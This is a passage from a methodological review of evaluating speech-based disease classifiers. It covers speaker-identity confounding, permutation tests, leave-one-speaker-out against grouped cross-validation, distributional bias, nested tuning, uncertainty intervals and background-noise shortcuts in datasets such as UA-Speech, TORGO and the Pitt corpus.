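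In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, the model's AUROC was 0.952 with the real diagnoses, and its median AUROC was 0.954 with shuffled diagnoses. In 58% of the shuffles, it did at least as well as with the real labels. The model had found no detectable sign of Parkinson's disease, and speaker identity alone could produce its whole score. The p-value never fell below 0.05 in 30 different random splits. The model did not detect the disease under a speaker-independent split either (p = 0.72).

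The task of tapping on the phone's screen gave a different result. The shuffled scores were again far above 0.5, so the model could recognise people by how they tapped. But with 22 people, only 1.4% of the shuffled scores matched or exceeded the real score, so the model had also learned something related to the disease. The evidence for this was weaker under a speaker-independent split (p = 0.055).

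Larger groups helped separate identity confounding from underfitting. For voice, identity confounding was weaker in the group of 240 people, and the real scores moved closer to the top of the shuffled range. Under a speaker-independent split, however, the model still showed no evidence of detecting disease after training on 120 people. For tapping, the evidence that the model could detect disease in new people became much stronger as the group grew to 290.

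Little was therefore partly right about tapping, since a training set of about 11 people was too small for the model to learn the disease well. But underfitting does not explain why meaningless labels produced high scores in both tasks. The weak result for voice applies only to these 13 measures and this model. Tougui and colleagues used a larger mPower group and got above-chance accuracy on new speakers in cross-validation.

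*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* suggests that voices may identify people better than tapping does. Background noise and the distance to the microphone may also have stayed similar across one person's home recordings. The permutation test cannot show whether the model identified people by their voices or by these recording conditions.

### What the permutation test can miss

The data may still contain signs of illness when the real score is no higher than the shuffled scores. Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, recorded 1,600 movements from 20 children with autism and 20 without as they reached for a bottle. Under a random split, a model separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, and a classifier trained to identify individual children was also 100% accurate.

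With the random split, the model did not score significantly higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones (p = 0.17). Yet it was 75% accurate on new children, significantly above chance (p = 0.01). Recognising the children had already raised the random-split score to its maximum, so detecting signs of autism could not raise it further.

Cavallo and colleagues also varied the number of children in the training set. Under the random split, accuracy was perfect with only 4 children. For new children, it was at chance with 4 or 10 training children, reached 61% with 20, and rose to 75% with 39. Models trained on few children clearly underfitted, but the perfect random-split score still depended on speaker identity, so the same gap can reflect both problems.

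The split also affected the model itself. When the researchers tuned the model's settings with a random split, its accuracy on new children was 58%, compared with 75% when they kept children separate during tuning. This qualifies the point on which Little and Varoquaux agreed, because changing the split used for tuning can improve a model, even though changing the split used for the final score does not.

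A small gap does not rule out identity confounding. In one simulation in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, people differed from one another and the disease also strongly affected the data. The AUROC was 0.97 under a random split and 0.95 when the model was tested on new people. The test still found identity confounding, but the disease was so easy to detect that recognising people added little.

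A real disease effect can also raise the shuffled scores slightly. In a simulation where people differed only by diagnosis, the median shuffled AUROC was 0.55. By chance, a shuffle can give most real patients the same new label, and detecting the disease then helps the model predict that label. With eight people, this happens in 34 of the 70 possible assignments. A median of 0.954 is therefore clear evidence that individual voices matter, but one only slightly above 0.5 is not.

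Age and other differences between the groups need separate checks, because shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with age as well as with disease. If patients are older than controls, a model may score higher with the real diagnoses than with shuffled ones only because it can detect age. This is why Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched the mPower groups by age.

Where matching is impossible, researchers can use the partial confounder test from *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022). The test shuffles people's ages in a way that preserves the relationship between age and diagnosis. If the real ages match the model's predictions more closely than the shuffled ages do, the predictions depend on age beyond what the diagnosis explains. The test uses existing predictions, so researchers don't have to retrain the model.

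Small datasets limit this test too. In Spisak's simulations with 50 observations, the test detected a confounder at least half the time when it explained about 12% of the variation in predictions, and almost every time when it explained more than 25%. In a speech dataset, each observation should be a speaker rather than a recording, because a person is nearly the same age in all of their recordings.

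### When recognising the speaker does not reveal the label

The permutation test assumes that each speaker has a single label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues left for future work the case where a speaker's label changes. In that case, a gap between splits can arise without identity confounding, as in Saeb and colleagues' activity data.

Kanthila and colleagues provide an example from speech recorded during awake brain surgery. They trained a personal model for each of nine patients, leaving out two with fewer than ten dysarthric clips. They also tested models on new patients using grouped five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of model using conventional acoustic measures.

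| Model | Personal models | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.850 | 0.644 |
| Simple neural network | 0.655 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.582 | 0.560 |

Adding pitch-shifted copies of the training clips changed the best personal result only slightly, to 0.851. Label memorisation cannot explain the advantage of the personal tree models, because each was trained and tested on a single patient. Identity was the same for every clip, so it could not help rank them. Each model more likely learned the difference between its patient's normal and impaired speech.

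Kanthila and colleagues think the gap measures how much doctors could gain by calibrating a model to the patient before surgery. The 0.850 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The two neural networks barely improved with personalised training, perhaps because one patient provides too few clips. The personalised models were also trained on labelled clips from the operation itself. A recording made beforehand would capture the patient's normal voice, but not the dysarthria that electrical stimulation causes during surgery.

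Some of the advantage may also come from training and test clips being close together in time. The researchers do not say whether they kept neighbouring clips in the same fold. If an episode of dysarthria lasted longer than one three-second clip, part of it could be in the training set and the rest in the test set. Training on the early part of an operation and testing on the later part would test calibration better.

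Better features also improved the results for new patients. The tree model's AUROC rose to 0.721 with the addition of embeddings from three layers of wav2vec 2.0 and other measures, and the best combined model reached 0.760. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from acoustic measures that transfer poorly between people. Kanthila and colleagues did not report results for personal models with the richer features, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

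Research on emotion in speech offers a larger set of comparisons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested seven published model designs on three collections of acted speech: RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE. Each actor performs every emotion, so knowing the actor does not reveal the emotion. Accuracy still fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when the researchers held out actors instead of splitting clips at random.

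The table gives five of the seven designs. Guessing the emotion at random would be right 12.5% of the time on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other two datasets.

| Model | Altered copies of clips | RAVDESS, 24 actors | EMO-DB, 10 actors | SAVEE, 4 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | No | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
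| Vision transformer on spectrograms | No | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu's experiment does not establish their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from speaker recognition. A model that recognised only the actor would identify the emotion no better than chance. To do better, it would also have to learn how that actor performs anger or sadness, which is a real emotional cue but may not transfer to other people.

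Altered copies of clips, for example with a different pitch or speed, may also have contributed to the largest drops. Four of the seven designs use such copies. For the random split, the researchers followed the common practice of making them before dividing the data, so a model could train on one version of a clip and be tested on another. When testing on new actors, they made copies only of the training clips. The four designs with copies lost 29 to 63 points, while the three without them lost 7 to 31. The designs differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the copies contributed. The range of 7 to 31 points is the safer estimate of the effect of holding out actors.

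Having too few actors probably contributes to the drop too. All seven designs had their largest drop on SAVEE, which has four actors, so holding one out leaves at most three for training. But the number of actors cannot be the only factor, because every design had its smallest drop on EMO-DB, which has fewer actors than RAVDESS.

The size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing a model. On EMO-DB, accuracy fell by 8 points for the vision transformer and 38 for the convolutional network, yet the two were almost equally accurate on new actors, at 53.4% and 54.9%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu warn that a weak model can have a small gap because it learned little in either condition.

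The frozen wav2vec 2.0 model did best on new actors. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that its embeddings may contain little information about the speaker, but they did not test this. Chiu and colleagues identified speakers from such embeddings with high accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the embeddings also contain emotional cues that different people share.

If a clinic will have labelled recordings of its patients, such a gap can give a rough idea of how much calibration might help, provided that the test uses earlier recordings to predict later ones. Polle and colleagues' fatigue models benefited from calibration.

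### Choosing the next check

A speaker-identification probe predicts who is speaking from the clinical model's features. It can show that the features contain information about identity, but not that the model uses it. For one of Yeh and colleagues' frozen models, the probe was 96% accurate. Looking up the diagnosis of each speaker it predicted would therefore have given the right diagnosis for at least 96% of segments, but the depression classifier was only 77% accurate on the same segments.

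A useful check is to train a classifier only to recognise people, then look up the diagnosis of each person it identifies. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* applies this to recordings of brain activity from people with and without major depression. The lookup gave an AUROC of 1.000, so identity was enough to explain the near-perfect score under a random split. An ordinary diagnostic model still scored 0.939 to 0.959 on people who were not in its training data, which shows that the recordings also contained something that distinguished the two groups.

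The table links common results to their most likely explanations. Several rows can apply to the same dataset.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels; high score with shared speakers, but new speakers score near the constant answer | Identity confounding, possibly with underfitting | Shuffle diagnoses by speaker; increase the number of training speakers |
| Shuffled diagnoses score far above chance, and the real score is no higher | Identity can account for the random-split score | Test new speakers, since a real sign of illness may be hidden |
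| The gap remains with the same test recordings and size-matched training sets | Meeting the test speakers helped; the amount of training data is not the cause | Match the number of speakers too; record the same people on another day |
| The score on new speakers rises steadily as training speakers are added | Underfitting from too few speakers | Recruit more people, especially from rare groups or severity levels |
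| A probe identifies speakers well, but the clinical score with shared speakers is modest | Identity is available, but the model makes limited use of it | Convert the probe's answers into diagnoses and compare the scores |
| Labels vary within speakers, and personal models do better | Calibration to the person, or similar neighbouring recordings | Train on earlier recordings and test on later ones |
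| Small gap, with low scores under both splits | A weak model or uninformative features | Compare both scores with the constant answer; try other features |
| Small gap, with high scores under both splits | A cue that transfers to new speakers, which may be illness or something else such as age | Match the groups or use a partial confounder test; test on another dataset |

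## Should speakers be held out one at a time or in groups, and how certain is the result?

Choosing between LOSO and grouped k-fold matters much less than using either one instead of a random split. On Tougui and colleagues' mPower data, LOSO and grouped k-fold accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. With only a few dozen speakers, the range of plausible scores is wide under either method.

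### Training size, cost and spread

The extra training speakers under leave-one-speaker-out (LOSO) matter most when a class has very few speakers, as in the middle severity levels of UA-Speech. They matter less in bigger groups; in Saeb and colleagues' activity data, training on 29 people instead of 15 lowered the error by only about two percentage points.

Fitting one model per speaker is practical for a linear classifier but can be too slow for a large neural network, especially if the researcher must also tune the network's settings in every fold.

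Baygin and colleagues recommend looking at each speaker's result, because an average can hide large differences. In their constructed example of 30 people, accuracy is 71% overall but ranges from 50% to 95% between individuals. LOSO gives these results directly, but grouped folds can provide the same breakdown because they also produce an out-of-fold prediction for every recording.

Results on real speech data can be even more uneven. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Non-Diagnostic Speech Data for Developing Parkinson's Disease Classifiers*, Zhong, Janse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech network on recordings from 60 Dutch speakers, half of them with Parkinson's disease, using ten speaker-independent folds of about six people each. Average accuracy was 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points across folds. The model classified more than 90% of recordings correctly for most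 speakers, but fewer than 30% for some. Retraining the model with different random seeds changed average accuracy by only about a point, but changed accuracy for 11 of the speakers by more than 50 points.

In Little and colleagues' exchange, Max Little objected that holding out one speaker at a time (LOSO) often gives high-variance estimates, because people differ so much and studies include so few of them. The spread of scores across folds is weak evidence for this. If accuracy varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 20 points, scores will vary by about 20 points across folds of one speaker and by about 8 across folds of six, although both schemes average over the same people. In Kanthila and colleagues' surgery data, the standard deviation of AUROC across folds was about 0.10 under LOSO and 0.04 under grouped five-fold, but the average scores of three classifiers differed by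 only about 0.03 between the schemes.

### When a fold has only one diagnosis

When each speaker has a fixed diagnosis, every leave-one-speaker-out test fold contains only one diagnosis, so its AUROC is undefined. Researchers therefore pool the out-of-fold predictions from all speakers and compute a single AUROC.

Gaël Varoquaux argued against both LOSO and pooling in the same exchange. He advised using 10% to 20% of the data for each test set and repeating the split many times, because one held-out case measures error poorly. He also considered it invalid to pool the test sets, because each test case is training data for the other folds, so information from the training sets can leak into the combined score.

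Pooling also has a practical problem because it compares a patient's output from one model with a healthy speaker's output from another, and the two models' outputs may be on different scales. One model's outputs might fall mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 and the other's between 0.5 and 0.9, even if both models rank their own test speakers correctly.

In a dataset of 20 speakers, Varoquaux's recommended test sets would contain only two to four people. A test set of two patients and two healthy speakers allows only four comparisons between a patient and a healthy speaker, so without ties its AUROC must be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Pooling the predictions for ten patients and ten healthy speakers allows 100 comparisons. Datta and Miranda Soberanis pooled predictions even with grouped folds, because some folds had only one or two of the eight healthy speakers in the UCI voice data.

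Researchers can check whether differences in scale between folds affect a pooled score. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, replaced the model's output for each person with that person's rank within their fold, then pooled the ranks. On wrist-movement data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, the AUROC was 0.928 before and after the change. The check works only if the folds have a similar mix of diagnoses, and it can't be used with LOSO because each fold contains only one speaker.

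### How LOSO can give a useless model an AUROC of zero

Pooling LOSO predictions can produce a misleading score even if all the models use the same scale. Suppose a dataset has 10 patients and 10 healthy controls, each with the same number of recordings. A model learns nothing from the voices and always outputs the share of patients in its training data.

When the held-out speaker is a patient, 9 of the 19 training speakers are patients, so the model outputs 9/19, or 0.474. When the held-out speaker is a control, it outputs 10/19, or 0.526. Every control therefore ranks above every patient, and the pooled AUROC is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is also 0, because the model classifies every patient as healthy and every control as ill.

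Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that removing one case from any dataset shifts the average training label in the opposite direction from that case's own label. They call this distributional bias. A model that outputs minus the training average would get a perfect AUROC of 1 without using the speech data. An AUROC well below 0.5 under LOSO therefore does not justify reversing the model's predictions and reporting the result as a success.

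Ordinary models are affected because their outputs stay close to the training average when they detect little signal. Austin and colleagues trained several models on random numbers with random labels, for which the AUROC should be 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour model averaged 0.48. With the strongest regularisation (the heaviest penalty on large weights), logistic regression scored exactly 0.

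The bias is smaller when the data contain a strong signal. When Austin and colleagues reanalysed four published medical models, correcting the bias raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.021. The correction had a larger effect on 49 public datasets cut to 50 cases each, where it raised the median AUROC for logistic regression from 0.74 under leave-one-out to 0.81. The bias can also affect which model a researcher chooses, because it lowers the scores of heavily regularised models most. This favours more flexible models, which are often riskier in a small dataset.

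Their main remedy is rebalanced leave-one-out. For each held-out case, the researcher also removes a random training case with the opposite label. In a speech dataset, the removed case should be all of one speaker's recordings. The table shows how this changes the 20-speaker example.

| Scheme | Output for a held-out patient | Output for a held-out control | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOSO | 9/19 = 0.474 | 10/19 = 0.526 | 0 |
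| Rebalanced LOSO | 9/18 = 0.5 | 9/18 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grouped five-fold, two patients and two controls per fold | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Grouped folds also remove the bias without discarding any training speakers, but only if every fold has exactly the same mix of diagnoses. In Austin and colleagues' simulations with five cases per fold, average AUROC was 0.50 when 20% of the cases were positive, but below 0.45 when 10% or 30% were, because a fold of five cannot be exactly 10% or 30% positive. The 24 patients and 8 controls in the UCI voice data divide evenly into four folds of six patients and two controls, or eight folds of three and one, but not into the usual five or ten folds.

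Austin and colleagues advise against the seemingly easier fix of subtracting the training average from each prediction. They found that it could make scores too high for some models, including nearest-neighbour models that use only a few neighbours.

Distributional bias is an example of the leak Varoquaux warned about, but exactly balanced folds make pooling much safer. For a dataset with a few dozen speakers and fixed diagnoses, stratified grouped folds are usually a better default than leave-one-speaker-out (LOSO). LOSO is still useful when a class has so few speakers that removing two at once would leave too little to learn from.

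### Choosing settings with nested folds

Most models have settings that a researcher must choose, such as the strength of regularisation or the number of training rounds. If the researcher tries many settings and reports the best cross-validation score, they have used the test speakers' data to choose the model, so the score will tend to be too high.

Nested cross-validation uses separate speakers for choosing and for testing. With 30 speakers, five outer folds, four inner folds and ten settings to compare, it works like this:

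1. Set aside six speakers as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the other 24 into four inner folds of six, keeping each speaker's recordings together.
3. For each setting, train on 18 speakers and score on the other six. Do this four times, so that each inner fold is scored once.
4. Train on all 24 speakers with the best setting, then score the six outer test speakers once.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

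Each outer fold may end up with a different setting, so the final score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of setting. The number of models to train is

outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

which is 5 × (4 × 10 + 1) = 205 here. LOSO at both levels would need 30 × (29 × 10 + 1) = 8,730.

The inner folds must also keep each speaker's recordings together. Otherwise, settings that help a model recognise speakers get higher inner scores, as probably happened with Cavallo and colleagues' autism model. Zhong and colleagues followed published code that contains this mistake. Their outer folds were speaker-independent, but they drew the validation recordings at random from the training set. Their test scores weren't inflated, because the test speakers were still new to the model, but they may have chosen a worse model than the data allowed.

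A more serious mistake is to use the test speakers to decide when training stops. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mistake in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* by training over 100,000 networks on recordings of brain activity. In ordinary LOSO, they kept the version of the network with the lowest error on the held-out person, then reported its accuracy on the same person. In nested LOSO, they used a different person to choose the version.

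For both Parkinson's disease and dementia, nested LOSO gave a higher accuracy for fewer than 10% of people. The training sets differed by only one person, so their size cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The fixed diagnoses probably made the problem worse, because all the held-out person's recordings have the same label and the version with the lowest error may be one that happens to predict that label more often.

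Nesting also changed which network looked best. A large network called DeepConvNet came first on both diseases under ordinary LOSO, with a median accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's disease, but the smallest network came first under nested LOSO. The problem also occurred with grouped folds. With ten folds, the nested score was higher than the ordinary score in only 4 to 9 of 30 comparisons, depending on the network. Some of the drop in nested scores could come from training on fewer people, since nesting held out an extra fold.

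In a very small dataset, nested tuning can leave too few speakers to choose settings reliably. Kanthila and colleagues had 11 speakers and tuned their grouped five-fold models on a single training speaker in each fold. The chosen settings could suit that speaker better than the others. When there are too few speakers to compare settings, fixing a simple model in advance may be better.

### Repeating the split with different speakers

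Any single division of speakers into grouped folds is arbitrary, and another could give a very different score. Alve predicted depressive symptoms from the smartphone data of 38 students, only 7 of whom were above the symptom threshold. Across six random divisions, with the procedure otherwise unchanged, AUROC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82. A researcher who tried only one division could have reported either a weak model or a promising one. Repeating grouped k-fold with new divisions reveals this variation, but LOSO can't reveal it because it has only one possible division.

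Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling only the rows leaves scikit-learn's default grouped folds unchanged, so every repeat uses the same folds. Ten repeats with a deterministic model could then give ten identical scores, making the result look perfectly stable.

According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, version 1.6 added an option to shuffle the speakers, but it is off by default. Researchers need to turn it on and use a new random seed for each repeat. They should also save the list of speakers in each fold and check that the divisions differ between repeats.

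### How uncertain is a score from 40 speakers?

Suppose a model classifies 32 of 40 new speakers correctly, an accuracy of 80%. One standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the range is about 65% to 90%. The data are therefore compatible with a model that misclassifies anywhere from one person in ten to one in three.

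If each speaker made 35 recordings and the model classified 80% of all 1,400 correctly, applying the same formula to recordings would give an interval of 78% to 82%. This interval is far too narrow, because the calculation treats 35 recordings of one person as if they came from 35 people. The interval for one diagnostic group is wider than the interval for all speakers. If 20 of the 40 speakers are patients and the model detects 16 of them, the interval for its detection rate is 58% to 92%. A study would need about 250 speakers to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

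Even a range of 65% to 90% is somewhat too narrow for a cross-validated score, because the formula assumes 40 independent results from one fixed model. Cross-validation combines results from several models with overlapping training sets.

### One score per speaker

To count speakers instead of recordings, a researcher has to combine the predictions for each speaker. Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues took a majority vote across each speaker's recordings in *Evaluating Pretrained Speech Embedding Systems for Dysarthria Detection Across Heterogenous Datasets* (2025). Alve averaged the predicted probabilities, which preserves the difference between confident and borderline predictions.

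When accuracy is calculated over recordings, people with more recordings count for more. Suppose one speaker has 54 recordings and the model gets all of them right, while another has one recording and the model gets it wrong. The accuracy is 98% for recordings but 50% for speakers. Baygin and colleagues explain that these figures measure different things. The first applies to a random recording from the pool, and the second to a random person. The second is usually more relevant to diagnosis.

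Combining each person's predictions can also raise the score, because errors on individual recordings partly cancel out. On the wrist-movement data, Alve's AUROC was 0.830 when scored by recording and 0.928 when scored by person. Researchers comparing two studies need to know which kind of score each one reports. They should also choose the rule for combining predictions before seeing the test results, since trying several rules and keeping the best can raise the score by luck.

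### Resampling speakers

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty for scores that have no simple formula, such as AUROC. For a dataset of 40 speakers, the procedure is:

1. Draw 40 speakers at random from the 40, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the out-of-fold predictions for each speaker drawn, twice if the speaker appears twice.
3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

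Each draw includes about 25 different people on average. Alve resampled people with and without the condition separately, so that every draw contained both. Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared two splits by using the same resampled speakers for both and computing the difference for each draw. This makes the comparison more precise, because a speaker who is hard to classify affects both scores.

The speaker-level bootstrap reuses existing predictions without retraining the models. It therefore shows how the score might change with different test speakers, but misses most of the variation from training on different speakers.

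### Correcting for overlapping training sets

Another common approach is to calculate an interval from the individual fold scores. Repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times gives 50 scores, but they are far from independent, because any two models in a repeat share most of their training speakers and every repeat uses the same people. The interval can therefore make the average look more precise than it is.

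Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied how the choice of training set affects the variance of such estimates. The correction now named after them, which Datta and Miranda Soberanis used, estimates the variance of the average as

σ² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)

where σ² is the variance of the fold scores, J is the number of scores, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. Ordinary statistics would use only σ²/J. With 50 scores from repeated five-fold cross-validation, the correction replaces 1/50 with 1/50 + 1/4, which makes the standard error about 3.7 times larger. If the fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, it rises from 0.014 to 0.052.

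Extra repeats cannot remove this uncertainty, because they add no new speakers. With 1,000 scores, the ordinary standard error would shrink to 0.003, but the corrected one would still be 0.050.

The method used to calculate the interval can change the conclusion. On the UCI voice data, the bootstrap interval for the gap between splits excluded zero, but the corrected interval from fold scores ran from −0.021 to 0.371. The same happened with the difference in R-squared on the telemonitoring data, where the corrected interval ran from −0.014 to 0.743. The corrected interval is much wider partly because it is meant to account for different training sets. R-squared is also very unstable in a fold of eight or nine patients, which makes the fold scores a poor basis for an interval.

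### Could the score be due to chance?

A model with no predictive ability may still score above 0.5 by chance. Alve simulated data with no real effect to measure how often several tests would wrongly report one. Each simulated dataset had 20, 40 or 80 people with 8 to 30 recordings each, and each recording had 12 measures. About 42% of the people had the condition, but none of the measures were related to it.

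Measures varied more between people (standard deviation 1.0) than between recordings of the same person (0.6), so the correlation between two recordings of the same person was about 0.74 on any one measure. At that correlation, 19 recordings from one person provide about as much information about the group average as 1.3 independent recordings.

All the tests used the same classifier and nested speaker-independent folds. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of datasets where no effect exists. The table shows how often each test did so.

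| Test | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test that treats recordings as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap of recordings | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap of people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Permutation of the full analysis | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Even with a correct split, tests based on recordings gave false findings in most datasets because they treated correlated recordings from the same person as separate evidence. The scores themselves were not inflated, since the average AUROC was between 0.477 and 0.534, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Adding people did not help, because each person also added more correlated recordings.

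Resampling people was much better but still produced false findings at two to three times the intended rate. The permutation test came closest to that rate. Alve ran only 40 to 60 simulations for each dataset size, so the percentages are rough. For example, the 10% figure for 20 people has an interval of 3% to 24%.

The permutation test shuffles the diagnoses among people and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the tuning. Unlike the test for identity confounding, which looks for speaker recognition under a random split, it asks whether a speaker-independent score is better than chance. Alve counts the real score as one of the shuffled ones, so that the p-value can never be zero. With B shuffles, this gives

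p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A researcher who balances the folds by diagnosis has to remake them after each shuffle of the diagnoses. When Alve first kept the original folds, the shuffled scores on the wrist-movement data averaged 0.471. Remaking the folds brought the average close to 0.5. Distributional bias probably explains the low average, because folds balanced for the real diagnoses are no longer balanced for the shuffled ones. The low average also made the real score look more impressive than it was.

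The permutation test was slightly less likely to detect real effects in small groups. With a fairly strong simulated effect and 20 people, it found the effect in 25% of datasets, compared with 37.5% for the bootstrap that resampled people. With 40 people, both found it in 51.7%. The bootstrap's apparent advantage at 20 people is hard to interpret because it also found an effect in 15% of datasets that had none.

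Wihlborg and colleagues also shuffled diagnoses by speaker, but compared the results differently. They tested 17 kinds of speech features on six dysarthria datasets, running grouped five-fold cross-validation 20 times with the real labels and 20 times with shuffled ones. They compared the two sets of scores with a t-test and found that 94 of the 102 combinations of feature type and dataset scored above chance. The t-test treats the 20 runs as independent, although they all use the same speakers. With enough runs, even a tiny difference would become significant. TORGO has 15 speakers, so in a simple test against guessing, a model would need to classify at least 12 of them correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

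### Choosing among eight pipelines

Researchers often try several combinations of features and model and report the best. Alve simulated this for 40 people, again with no real effect, and compared two versions of the permutation test. The first chose the best combination, then shuffled the diagnoses and retrained only that combination. The second repeated the search over all combinations after every shuffle.

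| Number of pipelines compared | False findings, winner chosen before shuffling | False findings, search repeated after each shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

With eight candidates, the first version found an effect in nearly a quarter of the datasets, because the real labels had eight chances to produce a high score and the shuffled labels had only one. The top 5% of shuffled scores began at an AUROC of 0.667 in the first version and 0.719 in the second, so a real score of 0.70 would look significant only in the first. Each figure comes from 25 to 30 simulations, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

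Alve also applied the permutation test to real data, using one pipeline chosen in advance. For wrist movement, none of 201 shuffles matched the AUROC of 0.928, giving p = 0.005. For the 38 students, the AUROC was 0.636 and the p-value was 0.17, and the model detected only one of the seven students with symptoms. The test cannot account for pipelines that a researcher tried and discarded before defining the analysis. Alve argues that only registering the analysis in advance or testing on new people can address this.

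## What can still inflate a score when every test speaker is new?

A speaker-independent split stops a model from gaining anything by memorising individual voices, but it does not remove cues that patients share for reasons other than their illness. If a clinic records patients on a noisy ward and controls in a quiet office, a new patient's recording will also contain ward noise, and a model that detects the noise will get the label right. Differences in age or sex between the groups have the same effect. Researchers can also let information about the test speakers into a model while processing the data, even if they keep those speakers' recordings out of training.

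### Silence that predicts the diagnosis

The clearest example comes from the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) separated the participants' speech from the interviewers' speech and the silences. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.) They kept one recording per person, so every test speaker was new, and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 with five-fold cross-validation.

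| Part of the recording | Accuracy, original audio | Accuracy after reducing noise and evening out volume |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% |

In the original audio, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did, but after cleaning it was nearly useless. Of the 267 people Liu and colleagues selected, 168 had Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time.

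Models trained on participants' speech also gave the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time when tested on the interviewer's voice. Given the results for silence, background noise is a more likely explanation than interviewers talking differently to people with dementia. In a Mandarin dataset, accuracy was only 64.1% for interviewers and 57.3% for silence. Cleaning barely changed the score for the full Mandarin recordings, so it probably did not remove much useful speech.

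Two standard dysarthria datasets have a similar problem. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated how loud the speech was relative to the noise. In UA-Speech, the average was 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for speakers with dysarthria. In TORGO, it was 2.1 and −4.0. They then tested seven classification methods on speech and non-speech segments separately, holding out one speaker at a time for testing.

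All seven methods did better on non-speech than on speech in UA-Speech, and six of the seven did in TORGO. One neural network classified 71.1% of TORGO speakers correctly from speech and 100% from non-speech. Frozen wav2vec 2.0 embeddings scored between 55% and 58% in every test. Schu and colleagues attribute this to wav2vec 2.0's resistance to noise, but always answering "dysarthria" would be right for 54% of the UA-Speech speakers. The classifier may have avoided the shortcut only because it learned very little from the embeddings.

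A difference in noise level can also come from the illness. *XPPG-PCA* (2025) treats the signal-to-noise ratio as both a possible sign of severity and a possible confound, because disordered speech has a different distribution of energy. A quiet voice lowers the ratio even in the same room. "Non-speech" segments may also contain breathing, or weak speech that the software missed. A high score on these segments shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on full recordings may not rely on it.

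Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five datasets. They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest, using three sets of features and the same type of classifier. They measured performance with weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class, weighted by the size of the class. The table gives the range of scores across the three feature sets, before any noise reduction, for the four datasets with a diagnosis to predict.

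| Dataset | Full recording | First second | Non-speech | Test speakers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 3 |
| DAIC-WOZ, extended (depression) | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 55 |
| NeuroVoz (Parkinson's) | 0.69–0.75 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 22 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's) | 0.74–0.87 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 7 |

In TORGO, non-speech gave a higher score than the full recording with all three feature sets. The first second of each recording also gave a high score, although 85% of the recordings had no detectable speech in that second. With only about three test speakers, one unusual recording session could have produced these results. Schu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested every speaker.

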